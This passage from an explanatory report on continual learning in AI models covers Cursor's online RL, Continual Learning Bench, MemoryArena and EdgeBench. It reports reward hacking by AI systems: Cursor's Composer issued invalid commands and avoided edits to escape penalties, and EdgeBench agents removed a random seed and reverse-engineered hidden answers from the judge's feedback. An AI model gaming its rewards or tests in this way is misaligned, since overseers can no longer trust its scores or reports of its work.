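| 64,000 | 12.5% | 13% | 100% |
| 128,000 | 6.25% | 6% | 99% |

The success rate closely follows the share of the text that attention could still reach, so the updates seem to have stored nothing that helped find the passkey. An assistant built this way might learn the general style of a firm's invoices but lose a customer's purchase-order number.

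A correction made on Monday would also be lost by Friday, because the model's weights (θ in the notation of the first section) change while it reads a document and return to their old values before the next one. A harness could save the changed layers, but the method is for reading one text, and the experiments did not test whether it can learn from a sequence of tasks. Training is also slow. On texts of 8,000 tokens, the length used for pre-training, it takes 3.4 times as long as training a full-attention model.

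Other systems use test-time training to solve a single problem. AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, generated easier variants of each problem and trained on them before attempting the original.

### Losing the ability to learn

A network that trains on many tasks in a row can also become worse at learning new ones, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Some units may output zero for every input, so they receive no gradient and never recover. Others become near copies of each other, and some weights grow so large that a normal training step hardly changes them. A newly initialized network may then learn the next task better than the one already trained.

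Continual backpropagation, which the reinforcement-learning pioneer Rich Sutton helped develop, estimates how much each unit contributes to the network's output and periodically resets a few of the least useful units to random starting values. It spares recently reset units so that they have time to learn. The connections leading out of a reset unit start at zero, so the reset does not immediately disturb the output. The method preserves the network's ability to learn but does not prevent forgetting, since a unit that contributes little to the current task may matter for an old one. The main evidence comes from image recognition and simulated walking robots, with networks far smaller than current language models. Loss of plasticity would be hard to detect in the self-distillation experiment, which had only three tasks.

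Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed think these obstacles can be overcome. They have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, according to the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. They call synthetic data "a big mistake". Zweiger and colleagues, by contrast, cite a projection that developers will have used all public human text by 2028, and argue that further progress will then depend on models generating their own training data. The experiments so far don't settle the disagreement because they still rely on information from people, such as questions with known answers for SEAL and expert solutions for self-distillation.

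### Cursor's frequent retraining

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, retrains its models on the reactions of its users. Its Tab model suggests what a programmer might type next, and the programmer can accept the suggestion or ignore it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. The model gets 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 for suggesting nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

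0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore does best to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent. The training method needs reactions to the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each new version before it can collect data for the next step. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and in September 2025 releasing a version and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours.

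The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. If the old model made 100 suggestions and users accepted 25, the new one would make 79 and users would accept 32 per cent of them, which is again about 25. On these figures, Tab mostly learned when not to make a suggestion. This helps programmers, but it does not show that the model learned to write better code.

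Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a post from March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates all the model's weights, and tests the new version for loss of ability before releasing it. In a comparison run on real users, Composer's edits were 2.28 per cent more likely to remain in the code, and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies. The gains are modest, and the only source for them is Cursor, which sells the product.

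Composer also learned to exploit mistakes in the reward. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model tried to use a tool with an invalid command, so the model learned to avoid a penalty by issuing such commands on tasks it would probably fail. It also began asking users questions to avoid making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Staff noticed through monitoring that the model was making fewer edits, and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder to hide, because they want their work done. But users can only react to faults they notice. A subtle tax error in an invoice program might go unnoticed for months, and the program would count as a success.

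People still direct much of this process. Software can collect reactions and compute updates around the clock, but staff decide what counts as success, choose the tests a new version must pass, and repair the reward when the model exploits it. They also make larger upgrades separately. For Composer 2.5, Cursor started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and trained it using more complex simulated tasks and new learning methods. Cursor's system comes close to on-the-fly learning, but it is still a very fast form of retraining.

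Composer also learns from users as a group. One firm's correction is a tiny part of the billions of tokens used in training, and if most other customers prefer a different layout, training will favour that layout. In March 2026, Cursor was only exploring ways to adapt Composer to particular organisations.

### Separate weights for each user

A model with 70 billion weights takes 140 GB at two bytes per weight, so separate copies for a million users would need 140 million GB. A LoRA module with 40 million weights takes 80 MB, so giving each user a module instead would need 80,000 GB. The system in *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) stores only about 32,000 numbers per user, or 64 GB for a million users, and feeds them to a shared model. Updating only these numbers steadily improved the system for users with long histories but helped less for those with short ones, who may also need updates to the parts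 of the system that all users share.

Each user's module needs training as well as storage. *WASP* (Xie, Liao and colleagues, 2026) avoids training each module separately by using a second network that reads a user's interactions and directly produces the weights of a LoRA module. The system keeps a compact summary of each user, so an update takes the same amount of computation however long the history is. Small modules also reduce the serving cost that Patel worries about, but they limit how much the system can learn about each user.

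Separate modules also protect privacy better than pooled updates. If a customer asks a company to erase the customer's data, the company can delete that customer's module. A pooled update mixes what the model learned from many customers in the same weights, so the company can't separate out what came from one of them. It might have to return to an earlier version of the model and repeat all the later training without that customer's data.

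### Learning from unreliable feedback

Cursor's method needs large batches of feedback because individual reactions are so noisy, and a single user doesn't provide enough. Many messages also give no reliable evidence of what a user prefers. *HyperTrace* (2026) lists greetings, typos and requests for clarification as examples. Its system keeps several possible explanations of a user's behaviour, written in ordinary language, and gives more weight to those that better predict the user's choices. For example, a user who picks a short answer might prefer short answers in general or might just be in a hurry, and later choices can help show which.

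Even a clear correction may apply only in some situations. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) tries to work out which changes a user's message supports, and when each should apply, before training them into the weights. The invoice assistant, for example, would need to learn to put tax on its own line in invoices but not in price quotes. An employee can check a condition written in a note, but after a weight update, someone would have to test the model on both kinds of document to find out whether it had learned the condition.

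### Undoing a bad update

Restoring an earlier version of the weights is simple, but it removes everything the model has learned since. A company that releases an update every five hours produces 67 in two weeks. If it then finds that the first was harmful, it can go back to the last good version and lose the other 66, or repeat their training from that version. Repeating the training would reuse users' reactions to the faulty model, which may not suit the repaired one. The company can also train the model to stop the unwanted behaviour, but that is another update and could cause forgetting too.

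Each update also makes earlier tests less reliable. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that this is a bigger drawback than the computing time an update takes. After a model's release, firms build up benchmark results, security reviews and compatibility tests that apply to one exact set of weights. The paper proposes a way for a model to keep learning without changing the compressed file that its developer released. It proves that training keeps the weights within the range that leaves the file unchanged, but it leaves unresolved one of the eight steps in its argument that a released model can keep learning.

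## Separating learning from prior ability

An assistant that prepares its fiftieth invoice well may have learned from the first 49, or it may have been able to do the job from the start. To tell which, a test has to measure what experience added to the ability the model already had.

### High scores and rising scores

A model can score well on a test of learning without learning much. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) had language models play 120 hands of poker against computer opponents with fixed habits, such as calling every bet. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with every earlier hand in its context, won 340 big blinds (a big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets and the usual unit for winnings). Only one of the other 11 systems won more. But the same model won 317 when it played each hand with no memory of the others, so experience seems to have added only 23.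 Gemini 3.1 Pro improved more, by 32, although it won far less overall, with 76 when it had its history and 44 when it did not.

A rising score is better evidence of learning, but only if the problems stay equally difficult. Suppose the invoice assistant gets 70 per cent of invoices right in March and 85 per cent in April. If more of the March invoices came from foreign customers, whose invoices are harder, the assistant may have learned nothing. A system can also learn while its score stays flat, if the problems get harder as it improves.

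Testers cannot separate learning from prior ability just by giving a model a series of problems from an existing benchmark. In *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), a talk published by Snorkel AI, Parth Asawa, who leads the project of that name at UC Berkeley, gave the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition. Solving one AIME problem helps little with the next because the problems have no common structure. A model that did no better on the fifteenth problem than on the first might therefore still be an excellent learner.

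### Good recall

Developers of memory systems often test them on recall, and LoCoMo, which Mem0's developers used, is a common choice. *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (Maharana, Lee and colleagues, 2024) introduced LoCoMo. Pairs of language-model agents with invented personalities and life events talked to each other, and human annotators corrected the conversations, which average 300 turns over up to 35 sessions. In the main test, models answer questions about what the speakers said. In 2024 they scored 56 per cent below people, and 73 per cent below on questions about time.

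*ContextFact* (2026) uses 1,540 of the questions, and most are simple, with 841 that can be answered with a single fact. It leaves out the adversarial questions, which were hard for 2024 models because those models tended to invent answers. It also uses LongMemEval, a similar test in which 78 of 500 questions concern facts that changed during the history. Those 78 come closer to concept drift, but they still test recall, not whether later work improves.

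*MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents with near-perfect LoCoMo results do badly when they have to act on their memories. Each of its 701 tasks is a chain of smaller jobs in separate sessions. In one, an agent buys a television and must later choose a stand wide enough for it. Each system's average completion rate across the kinds of task was between 9 and 20 per cent, and none completed any task that involved planning a group trip.

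These results show that good recall is not enough, but low scores are as hard to interpret as high ones. Each traveller's itinerary has 30 slots with constraints that depend on other travellers' plans, and filling them would be hard even for an agent that remembered everything. The main results include no run without memory, so they do not show how much of each score came from remembering.

### Six tasks with a hidden pattern

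Continual Learning Bench, published in June 2026, runs each system through a sequence of related problems twice. In the stateful run the system keeps whatever it has learned, and in the stateless run it starts every problem afresh. The benchmark has 301 problems in six sequences:

| Task | Problems | What a system can discover | What changes along the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio monitoring | 90 scans | which channels transmitters use, including those now silent | more channels become active in each third |
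| Bug fixing | 19 bugs | where code and tests sit in a repository | the repository, after 9 bugs |
| Disease studies | 20 datasets | which traits predict survival | each study records different variables under different names |
| Database questions | 40 questions | table layout and quirks in the data | the database, after 20 questions |
| Poker | 120 hands | the opponent's habits | the opponent, four times |
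| Furniture sales | 12 yearly forecasts | growth rates for groups of products and shops | which shop's sales are visible |

Asawa and colleagues accept a task only if it meets three conditions. A system without experience must score well below the maximum, so that there is room to learn. The problems must share a structure that the system can discover but could not have known from training. And earlier problems must produce information that helps with later ones.

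Radio monitoring meets the first condition unusually well. A single scan shows only the transmitters active at that moment, but the score depends on listing them all. Without memory, all 12 systems averaged 0.22 out of 1, regardless of how capable the model was. With memory, the averages ranged from 0.22 to 0.51. Since the systems scored the same without memory, these differences come from how well each one used earlier scans.

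The disease task is less convincing. It gives a system no score after each study, so the system can check its conclusions only by comparing studies. In his talk, Asawa said it is hard to expect continual learning where there is no feedback. The top-ranked system, with its full history in context, scored close to zero on this task and gained little from experience. Asawa and colleagues attribute this to misleading correlations in the data, but the lack of feedback may also have contributed.

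Two of the paper's authors review each proposed task. Two or three experts in the field then judge whether it is realistic, whether knowledge from early problems helps later, and whether performance should measurably improve. They spent an average of 2.14 hours on each round of review. This process checks the task's design but doesn't prove that a person could learn the pattern. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, the project's public page, says work on human baselines for some tasks is under way.

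Most systems completed each task five times, with the problems in a different order where the task allowed it. Averaging the results reduces the effect of a lucky order. Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, generally completed each task only once because of its cost.

### Forty questions about one database

In the database task, the system plays a data engineer who is new to a company. It receives a ten-table database of Amazon reviews of office products, electronics and musical instruments, but no description of how the tables are laid out. An expert wrote 40 questions about the data, such as how many verified purchases there are in electronics. The system may run up to 15 queries before answering each question.

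The designers made the database confusing in realistic ways. They shortened column names, so "price" became "prc". They stored electronics prices in whole cents and other prices in dollars. One column in the office products data holds an out-of-date average rating, and only for 30 per cent of products.

A correct answer earns

r = 1 − (queries used) / 15,

and a wrong answer earns zero. Suppose a system without memory needs three queries to find the electronics reviews, identify the column for verified purchases and count them. It scores 0.80. A system that learned the layout from earlier questions needs one query and scores 0.93. The benefit is much larger when experience prevents a wrong answer. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history, much of the improvement came from avoiding the zeros that it often got without memory.

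After question 20, the database migrates to a new version. Electronics products get a second price column with updated prices, but the old column stays, so a query that uses it still runs and returns a plausible but wrong number. The dates of musical instrument reviews move into separate year and month columns, and 30 per cent of the old timestamps disappear. According to the paper, the system must detect the migration. Asawa said in his talk that the model is told about it and finds out when its answers are wrong, so the hard part is working out which of its old facts still hold.

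### Gain and normalised gain

Gain is the difference between a system's average scores in the two runs:

g = r_stateful − r_stateless

Because both runs use the same problems, a hard problem lowers both scores and does not count against learning. To compare tasks scored in different units, Asawa and colleagues divide the gain by the headroom, which is the most the system could have gained:

normalised gain = g / (r_max − r_stateless)

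Suppose the maximum score is 1. A system that goes from 0.40 to 0.55 gains 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, or 25 per cent of its headroom. A second system goes from 0.70 to 0.73, gaining 0.03 out of a possible 0.30, or 10 per cent. The second system does better work, so a buyer might reasonably prefer it, but the first learned more. In the database task, the best result came from Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, which rose from 0.205 to 0.551, gaining 0.346 out of a possible 0.795, or about 44 per cent.

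Gain can mislead when a system starts from a low score. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad (notes that the model rewrites as it works) had the lowest score of any system on the disease studies. It still had the largest gain, because it scored even lower without the notes. Asawa acknowledges this problem, and the benchmark reports scores and costs alongside gain. Its normalised reward compares every system with the same baseline, the score of GPT-5.4 without memory.

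Systems also cannot fully reach the maximum. In the database task, r_max is based on correct answers with no queries, although almost any question about the data needs at least one. In poker, it is the estimated winnings of an expert who knows each opponent's strategy from the first hand. A normalised gain of 25 per cent therefore does not mean that a system learned a quarter as much as a good human learner would.

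### What the systems gained

The table groups the results by model and shows averages over the six tasks as percentages. The cost is for one run through all six tasks. "Full history" means that everything so far stays in the context, which is plain in-context learning.

| Model | Method | Normalised gain | Normalised reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history | 25.4 ± 3.6 | 22.3 | $30.40 |
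| | Claude Code | 23.9 ± 5.7 | 19.0 | $38.60 |
| | Notepad | 18.2 ± 3.4 | 3.5 | $31.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 20.2 ± 5.9 | 15.1 | $18.30 |
| | Full history | 20.1 ± 9.1 | 20.1 | $18.40 |
| | Codex | 14.6 | 6.6 | $27.20 |
| | ACE | 8.6 ± 2.5 | 4.6 | $62.80 |
| | Notepad | 7.8 ± 3.0 | 8.0 | $14.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Full history | 19.5 ± 4.1 | 10.2 | $49.60 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Full history | 16.4 ± 3.8 | 8.0 | $7.60 |
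| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Notepad | 9.4 ± 3.0 | −0.2 | $13.30 |
| | Full history | 6.2 ± 3.8 | −5.6 | $15.20 |

The best system, Sonnet 4.6 with its full history, captured about a quarter of its headroom on average. It captured 71 per cent in furniture sales, which accounts for nearly half of that average, and 3 per cent in poker. ACE, which keeps a playbook of lessons, cost the most and gained 8.6 per cent.

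Opus 4.7 gained less than the cheaper Sonnet 4.6, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained less than the much cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. This is some evidence that gain measures something other than general ability, though it rests on two pairs of models.

In poker, 5 of the 12 systems won less with memory than without it. The worst case was Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad, whose winnings fell from 317 big blinds to 115. A system that records a wrong judgment about its opponent may play worse than one that considers each hand separately.

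### Does a full history beat a memory system?

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain in-context learning outperforms systems built to manage memory, and their results support this for some pairs. With Sonnet 4.6, full history beat the notepad by 7 points, and the intervals do not overlap. With GPT-5.4, full history beat ACE by more than 11 points. ACE learned almost nothing from 90 scans on the radio task, where full history did best.

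Mem0, however, matches full history on gain with GPT-5.4, at 20.2 per cent against 20.1. Dividing each task's gain by its headroom shows that the tie conceals large differences:

| Task | Full history | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|
| Radio monitoring | 38% | 20% |
| Bug fixing | 7% | 27% |
| Disease studies | −2% | −3% |
| Database questions | 24% | 36% |
| Poker | −4% | −2% |
| Furniture sales | 57% | 42% |

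Full history leads on radio monitoring and sales by much more than the run-to-run variation. Mem0's leads are less certain, especially on bug fixing, where the results with full history varied widely. A plausible reason for the pattern is that a fact about a table or a source file can stand alone as a short memory, whereas a sales forecast draws on many earlier numbers at once.

Mem0's tie on gain also depends on its starting point. Its stateless score was lower than full history's on five of the six tasks, which left it more room to improve. On normalised reward, which uses a common starting point, full history leads by 20.1 (± 9.1) to 15.1 (± 6.4), but with intervals that wide the lead could be chance.

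Gemini 3.1 Pro gained more with the notepad (9.4 per cent) than with full history (6.2 per cent), though the intervals overlap here too. The team tested Mem0 and ACE only with GPT-5.4, so this benchmark doesn't show how either would perform with the Claude or Gemini models.

The intervals for gain are also too narrow, because they reflect only the variation between stateful runs. The team ran each stateful sequence up to five times but each stateless baseline only once. In poker, GPT-5.4's stateless winnings ranged from 65 to 142 big blinds across its five harnesses. Some of that spread may come from the harnesses and some from luck. On the disease studies, GPT-5.4 with a notepad had a stateless total of 1.38, while the other four GPT-5.4 systems had between 0.38 and 0.99. If the notepad had started from the same baseline as full history on that task, its average gain over all six tasks would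 have been 12.0 per cent instead of 7.8 per cent.

Asawa's intuition is that a full history does so well because a model that keeps notes may rely on what it has already written and have more trouble revising it when new information arrives. Asawa said a proper answer would require studying individual failures. The failures of repeatedly rewritten memories in earlier experiments are consistent with this intuition.

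The length of the history probably matters too. *MemoryArena* also found that external memory beat a full history on some tasks but not others. Agents using the same small GPT-5 model completed 58 per cent of purchases in the shopping tasks with a full history and 45 per cent with Mem0. In web searches, where the records can exceed 120,000 tokens, they found the final answer in 6 per cent of tasks with a full history and 24 per cent with Mem0. The paper suggests that such long records overload the model and preserve its early mistakes.

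The evidence therefore supports a more limited conclusion than the one Asawa and colleagues draw. When the history fits comfortably in the context, a memory system needs to be shown to perform better than keeping everything there, and several do not perform better. Mem0 may do so on some tasks.

### Splitting gain into stability and plasticity

Two systems with the same gain may have learned in different ways. One may carry knowledge over when conditions change, while the other starts again and adapts quickly. To separate these, Asawa and colleagues divide each sequence at the points where conditions change, such as the database migration. The first problem after each change, together with the first problem of the whole sequence, forms a boundary group. On these problems the system has had no feedback under the new conditions, so any gain must come from earlier experience. They call this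 part stability, and the gain on all other problems plasticity:

stability = f × (average gain on boundary problems) / (r_max − r_stateless)

plasticity = (1 − f) × (average gain on other problems) / (r_max − r_stateless)

Here f is the share of problems in the boundary group, and the two parts add up to the normalised gain.

The database task has two boundary problems, questions 1 and 21, so f is 2/40. Question 1 cannot add to stability because no experience precedes it. Suppose the stateless score is 0.2 on every question, so the headroom is 0.8. Even a perfect answer to question 21 would give an average boundary gain of 0.4, and stability would be 0.05 × 0.4 / 0.8, or 2.5 per cent. Plasticity could reach 95 per cent. Low stability may therefore reflect only the small number of boundary problems, and comparing systems is more informative than comparing stability with plasticity.

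Asawa and colleagues report stability values of 13.5 and 9 per cent for two systems on radio monitoring. The formula's maximum for three stages and 90 scans is about 4 per cent, so the reported values must be on a different scale or based on a finer division of the task.

Of the systems compared, Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad was the most stable but adapted less well to new information. Claude Code and full history showed the most plasticity. ACE and GPT-5.4 with full history had almost no stability, which suggests that they gained mainly from repeated problems of the same kind and lost the benefit when conditions changed.

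"Stability" here means something narrower than keeping what was learned. A system gets credit for using old knowledge under new conditions, but it is not retested under the old ones. For example, the database never returns to its first version. Poker comes closer to testing retention, because two types of opponent return later in the sequence.

In an example from furniture sales, the system was an unstable learner, each time letting its latest result outweigh everything it had seen before. After seeing the score for its forecast of sales of a king-size bed in New York, it treated the forecast as too high and made the next one flat, at about 230 a year. When that scored slightly lower, it treated 230 as too low and forecast growth from 321 to 580 over five years.

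The paper's example of failed plasticity is harder to classify. In the fifteenth disease study, the system had to estimate survival for 36 groups of patients, but it could not identify 28 of them from that study's data. It had seen relevant evidence in earlier studies but decided that those groups did not apply, and gave all 28 the same estimates. Asawa and colleagues treat this as a failure to adapt, but it could equally be a failure to use what the system already knew, which stability should measure.

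### Short sequences and missing systems

The sequences contain between 12 and 120 problems, while an office assistant might prepare thousands of invoices. Asawa and colleagues kept the sequences short to limit cost and running time, and because longer sequences are harder for experts to check. A longer test could change the ranking. The full history would eventually no longer fit in the context window, and Asawa asks whether in-context learning would get worse and weight updates look better over hundreds or thousands of problems.

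No system in the benchmark updates its weights, so the results don't cover methods that do, such as self-distillation or sparse memory fine-tuning. Asawa cited a shortage of computing hardware and doubted that many current weight-updating methods could learn well enough on realistic tasks, though he still expects them to win in the long run. The benchmark also omits open-weight models, and every task has an answer that a program can score. Testing whether a system learns a preference, such as the invoice layout, would require real or simulated users, and Asawa considers user simulation notoriously hard.

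On 25 November 2026, the public leaderboard still listed only the 12 systems from the paper, although Snorkel AI was already showing results for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on other benchmarks. The leaderboard therefore doesn't yet show whether newer models learn better from experience.

Some of the leaderboard's figures also differ from those in the paper. For GPT-5.4, the leaderboard puts Mem0 ahead of full history, with gains of 22.4 and 18.9 per cent, while the paper has them level. The notepad's gain is 15.6 per cent, double the 7.8 in the paper. The page does not explain the changes, but the disease studies task could account for the notepad's. The notepad's loss on that task lowered its average in the paper by 8 points, and counting the loss as zero would raise the average to 15.8. The order of the memory systems therefore depends on how the benchmark treats a single task.

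### A different benchmark called CL-bench

Asawa and colleagues shorten their benchmark's name to CL-Bench, which is easily confused with *CL-bench*, an unrelated test from Tencent and Fudan University (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). *CL-bench* tests context learning, the ability to use new knowledge in a text that the model has just received. Other papers, including *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026), write its name with a capital B.

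The Tencent test has 500 texts and 1,899 tasks. One text might set out the legal system of an invented country, and the model has to decide cases under it. Experts wrote the material so that a model could not know it from training. When Dou and colleagues removed the texts to check this, the model they tested solved less than 1 per cent of the tasks. Like a stateless run, this check shows that prior knowledge cannot explain the scores.

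However, the test gives the model the knowledge, so the model does not have to discover it. About half the tasks build on earlier ones about the same text, but the test does not compare a model that keeps its experience with one that starts afresh. The best model, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7 per cent of tasks. This is not directly comparable with the top score of 25.4 per cent on Continual Learning Bench, which measures the share of possible improvement.

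## Measuring how fast an agent improves in an unfamiliar environment

Gain measures how much experience helped over a series of problems. An agent may also have to learn within one large problem, and the time this takes matters to whoever is paying for the work. Three tests from 2026 measure the speed of improvement in different ways. EdgeBench tracks an agent's score over at least 12 hours on one task. ARC-AGI-3 counts the moves an agent needs to master a new game, and Learn2Play Bench has an agent play a game with strange rules several times.

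### Twelve hours on one task

*EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) comes from Seed, the AI research team at the Chinese technology company ByteDance. It describes 134 tasks in science, software engineering, optimisation, office work, formal mathematics and games, and puts the average human effort at 57 hours per task.

An agent gets feedback from two sources. It can run tests and simulators in its own workspace without limit, and it can submit its work to a judge, a separate program with hidden tests that returns a score or a diagnosis. The harness also scores the work at fixed intervals without telling the agent, so the researchers can follow its progress between submissions.

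In one task, GPT-5.5 had to reconstruct the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. Its score rose from 42.8 out of 100 on its first valid submission to 67.0 at the end of the 12-hour run. It made 224 submissions in that time, but only 27 raised its best score by at least a tenth of a point. The largest jump, from 52.3 to 59.7, came in the fifth hour, when the agent used the judge's feedback to focus on the motion of the two orbiting objects, which had the most weight in the score. It recalibrated its model of that motion instead of rewriting the whole analysis.

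### A curve for average progress

Most single tasks show the same uneven pattern of plateaus and jumps. But when Zhu and colleagues averaged each model's best score so far over all 134 tasks, the result closely followed a smooth curve:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

Here t is the time spent on the task and S(t) is the average best score up to that time. S_max is the ceiling the curve approaches, t_mid is the time when it reaches half the ceiling, and β sets how steeply it climbs. The team calls the curve a log-sigmoid because it is S-shaped when time is plotted on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling of time covers the same distance.

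Suppose S_max is 60, t_mid is 1 hour and β is 0.8. The score is 30 after one hour and 60 / (1 + 0.5^0.8), or about 38, after two. It reaches 53 after 12 hours and 56 after 24, so the second 12 hours add only 3 points. The score reaches 10 per cent of S_max after about 4 minutes and 90 per cent after nearly 16 hours. If β were 1.6, it would reach those levels after 15 minutes and 4 hours.

The real averages also rose quickly and then slowed:

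| Model | After 2 hours | After 12 hours | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 51.3 | 12.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 48.4 | 11.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 39.3 | 9.6 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 37.4 | 11.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 31.0 | 7.7 |

Every model had reached at least 69 per cent of its final score after two hours. GLM-5.1 finished far behind Opus 4.8 but gained nearly as many points after the second hour, so the models rank differently by score than by late improvement.

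The log-sigmoid fits each model's results extremely closely, with an R² of at least 0.997 (1 would be perfect). But many rising curves with three adjustable parameters would fit well, because an average of best scores can only rise and averaging smooths it. Three other S-shaped curves had typical errors of 0.40 points, compared with 0.39 for the log-sigmoid, and a straight line on the logarithmic time scale missed by only 0.7 points. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the data don't show which S-shaped curve is best, and they prefer the log-sigmoid for theoretical reasons.

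In a harder test, curves fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the rest of the 12 hours with a typical error below one point. However, Opus 4.8 gained only 3.2 points between the sixth hour and the twelfth, so a forecast of no change would also have been fairly close. The curve also fitted longer runs well, including 28 hours on 80 tasks and 72 hours on 18 tasks.

### Why progress might take this shape

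The theory treats a task as a network of small pieces of score. Each piece the agent has already earned can help it earn others, as a working program makes the next bug easier to find. Let x be the share of the reachable score that the agent has earned. Progress then depends on both what it can build on, x, and what is left to earn, 1 − x:

dx / d(ln t) = β x(1 − x)

Solving this equation gives the log-sigmoid. Progress is fastest at the halfway point, where x(1 − x) is 0.25, and slower at 10 or 90 per cent, where it is 0.09.

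The theory uses the logarithm of time on the assumption that each step up in difficulty multiplies the search time. If the first level takes one hour, the second two, the third four and the fourth eight, an agent clears three levels in 7 hours and four in 15. Equal steps in difficulty therefore correspond roughly to equal steps in the logarithm of time.

Zhu and colleagues list several conditions under which the curve should fail to fit. A task may have a bottleneck that blocks all later progress, or a single test worth much of the score. The ceiling may move if a long run allows approaches that a short one does not. Some environments also run on their own schedule. If an invoice assistant hears from the accountants only at the end of each month, the number of months matters more than the hours of work.

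The theory also requires that the tasks reach their halfway points at about the same time and progress at similar speeds. This seems doubtful because the individual curves vary so much. The average of task curves with scattered halfway points can still look smooth and S-shaped, as noted in the paper, so the good fit is weak evidence for the proposed mechanism.

### Luck, saved work and longer contexts

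EdgeBench uses the best score so far, so a curve never shows when an agent damages its own work. The curve can also rise through luck. During development, one agent playing the dungeon game NetHack removed a fixed random seed so that its results would vary more. Its best score in 311 submissions was 1,501, and its average was 484.

Another agent had to simulate fluid flow around a cylinder. Over more than 400 submissions, it used the judge's error reports to work out the hidden answers. Its table of answers scored a perfect 1, while the best real simulation scored 0.165. Zhu and colleagues revised or removed the affected tasks, limited submissions and made the judge's feedback less detailed where it could reveal answers.

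One experiment tested how much of the improvement came from repeated chances. Opus 4.8 attempted each of 17 tasks in two ways, with 12 hours for each. In the first, it worked in one continuous run and kept its files and feedback. In the second, it made six separate two-hour runs that each started from nothing, and only the best result counted. The continuous run averaged 43.0, against 36.1 for the best of six.

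Luck alone cannot explain the 6.9-point difference, but learning may not account for all of it. The continuous run also kept its half-finished work, while each fresh run had to build a first version again. A run that kept its notes but lost its program would help separate the effect of learning from the effect of keeping unfinished work.

In another experiment, on 14 tasks, a harness restarted the agent with an empty context at least every two hours but kept its files, a progress note and the judge's feedback. GPT-5.5 averaged 43.4 with restarts and 42.6 in one continuous session. GPT-5.4 averaged 27.6 with restarts and 26.1 without. Clearing the context seems to have done these agents little harm, as long as the files and notes survived.

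A larger context window still helped Opus 4.8. After two hours on 42 tasks, it scored 5.8 points higher with a million-token window than with a 200,000-token window. After 12 hours, the gap was 4.4 points. One would expect the gap to grow over time if the benefit came mainly from remembering a long history, so the larger window may have helped more with reading the task materials or avoiding early compaction.

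The size of the context window also affects how models rank. In the main test, Opus 4.8 ran mostly in Claude Code with the million-token window, while GPT-5.5 ran in Codex with a 256,000-token window. Opus 4.8 finished 2.9 points ahead, which is less than it gained from the larger window on the 42 tasks.

### Does learning speed double every three months?

Zhu and colleagues also claim that newer models learn faster, with learning speed doubling roughly every three months. They define learning speed as the number of points a model gains in two hours. To reduce the effect of prior knowledge, they selected 18 tasks on which the models' first attempts scored about the same, close to 7 points on average.

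Learning speed rose about eightfold in the 221 days between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. That is three doublings, or one about every 74 days. The three-month estimate comes from a line through the two leading models at each release date. A doubling time of 91 days would have produced a 5.4-fold rise over that period. With so few models over seven months, the estimated doubling time depends heavily on which ones the line includes.

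Some evidence supports the claim. Later models turned a larger share of their submissions into new best scores, and the number of submissions did not rise consistently, so more attempts do not explain the trend. But models with equal first scores may not have started with equal knowledge, since a newer model might submit the same weak solution first and already know a better one. Separating prior knowledge from learning would require a control without experience for each model, as in the gain metric, but the team ran its restart control only on Opus 4.8.

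Progress measured in hours also depends on how fast the provider runs the model. In the invented case above, if waiting for tests took no time, the same model running twice as fast would reach 45 points instead of 38 in two hours. It would appear to learn faster even though it learned no more from each step. Service failures also affect the curves, and GPT-5.4 had many more of them than GPT-5.5, especially after the sixth hour. Zhu and colleagues consider it appropriate to count these failures because a customer would face them too, but this means the curves measure the service as well as the model.

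The trend also cannot continue for long on this scale. A gain that doubles every three months grows sixteenfold in a year. A model that starts at 7 points can gain at most 93, so growth could continue at this rate for another year only if the leading model now gained fewer than 6 points in two hours.

ByteDance Seed ran all these experiments itself. The *EdgeBench* announcement offers 51 of the tasks and the evaluation software to the public, so other groups can repeat part of the work. The most useful follow-ups would be running the control for luck on more models and checking the learning-speed trend on other tasks.

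### Counting moves instead of hours

ARC-AGI-3 avoids the problem of serving speed by counting actions. It is a set of turn-based puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, which also publishes the coloured-grid puzzles described earlier. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, an agent gets no instructions, so it has to explore the game, work out how things move and what the goal is, and then plan a solution.

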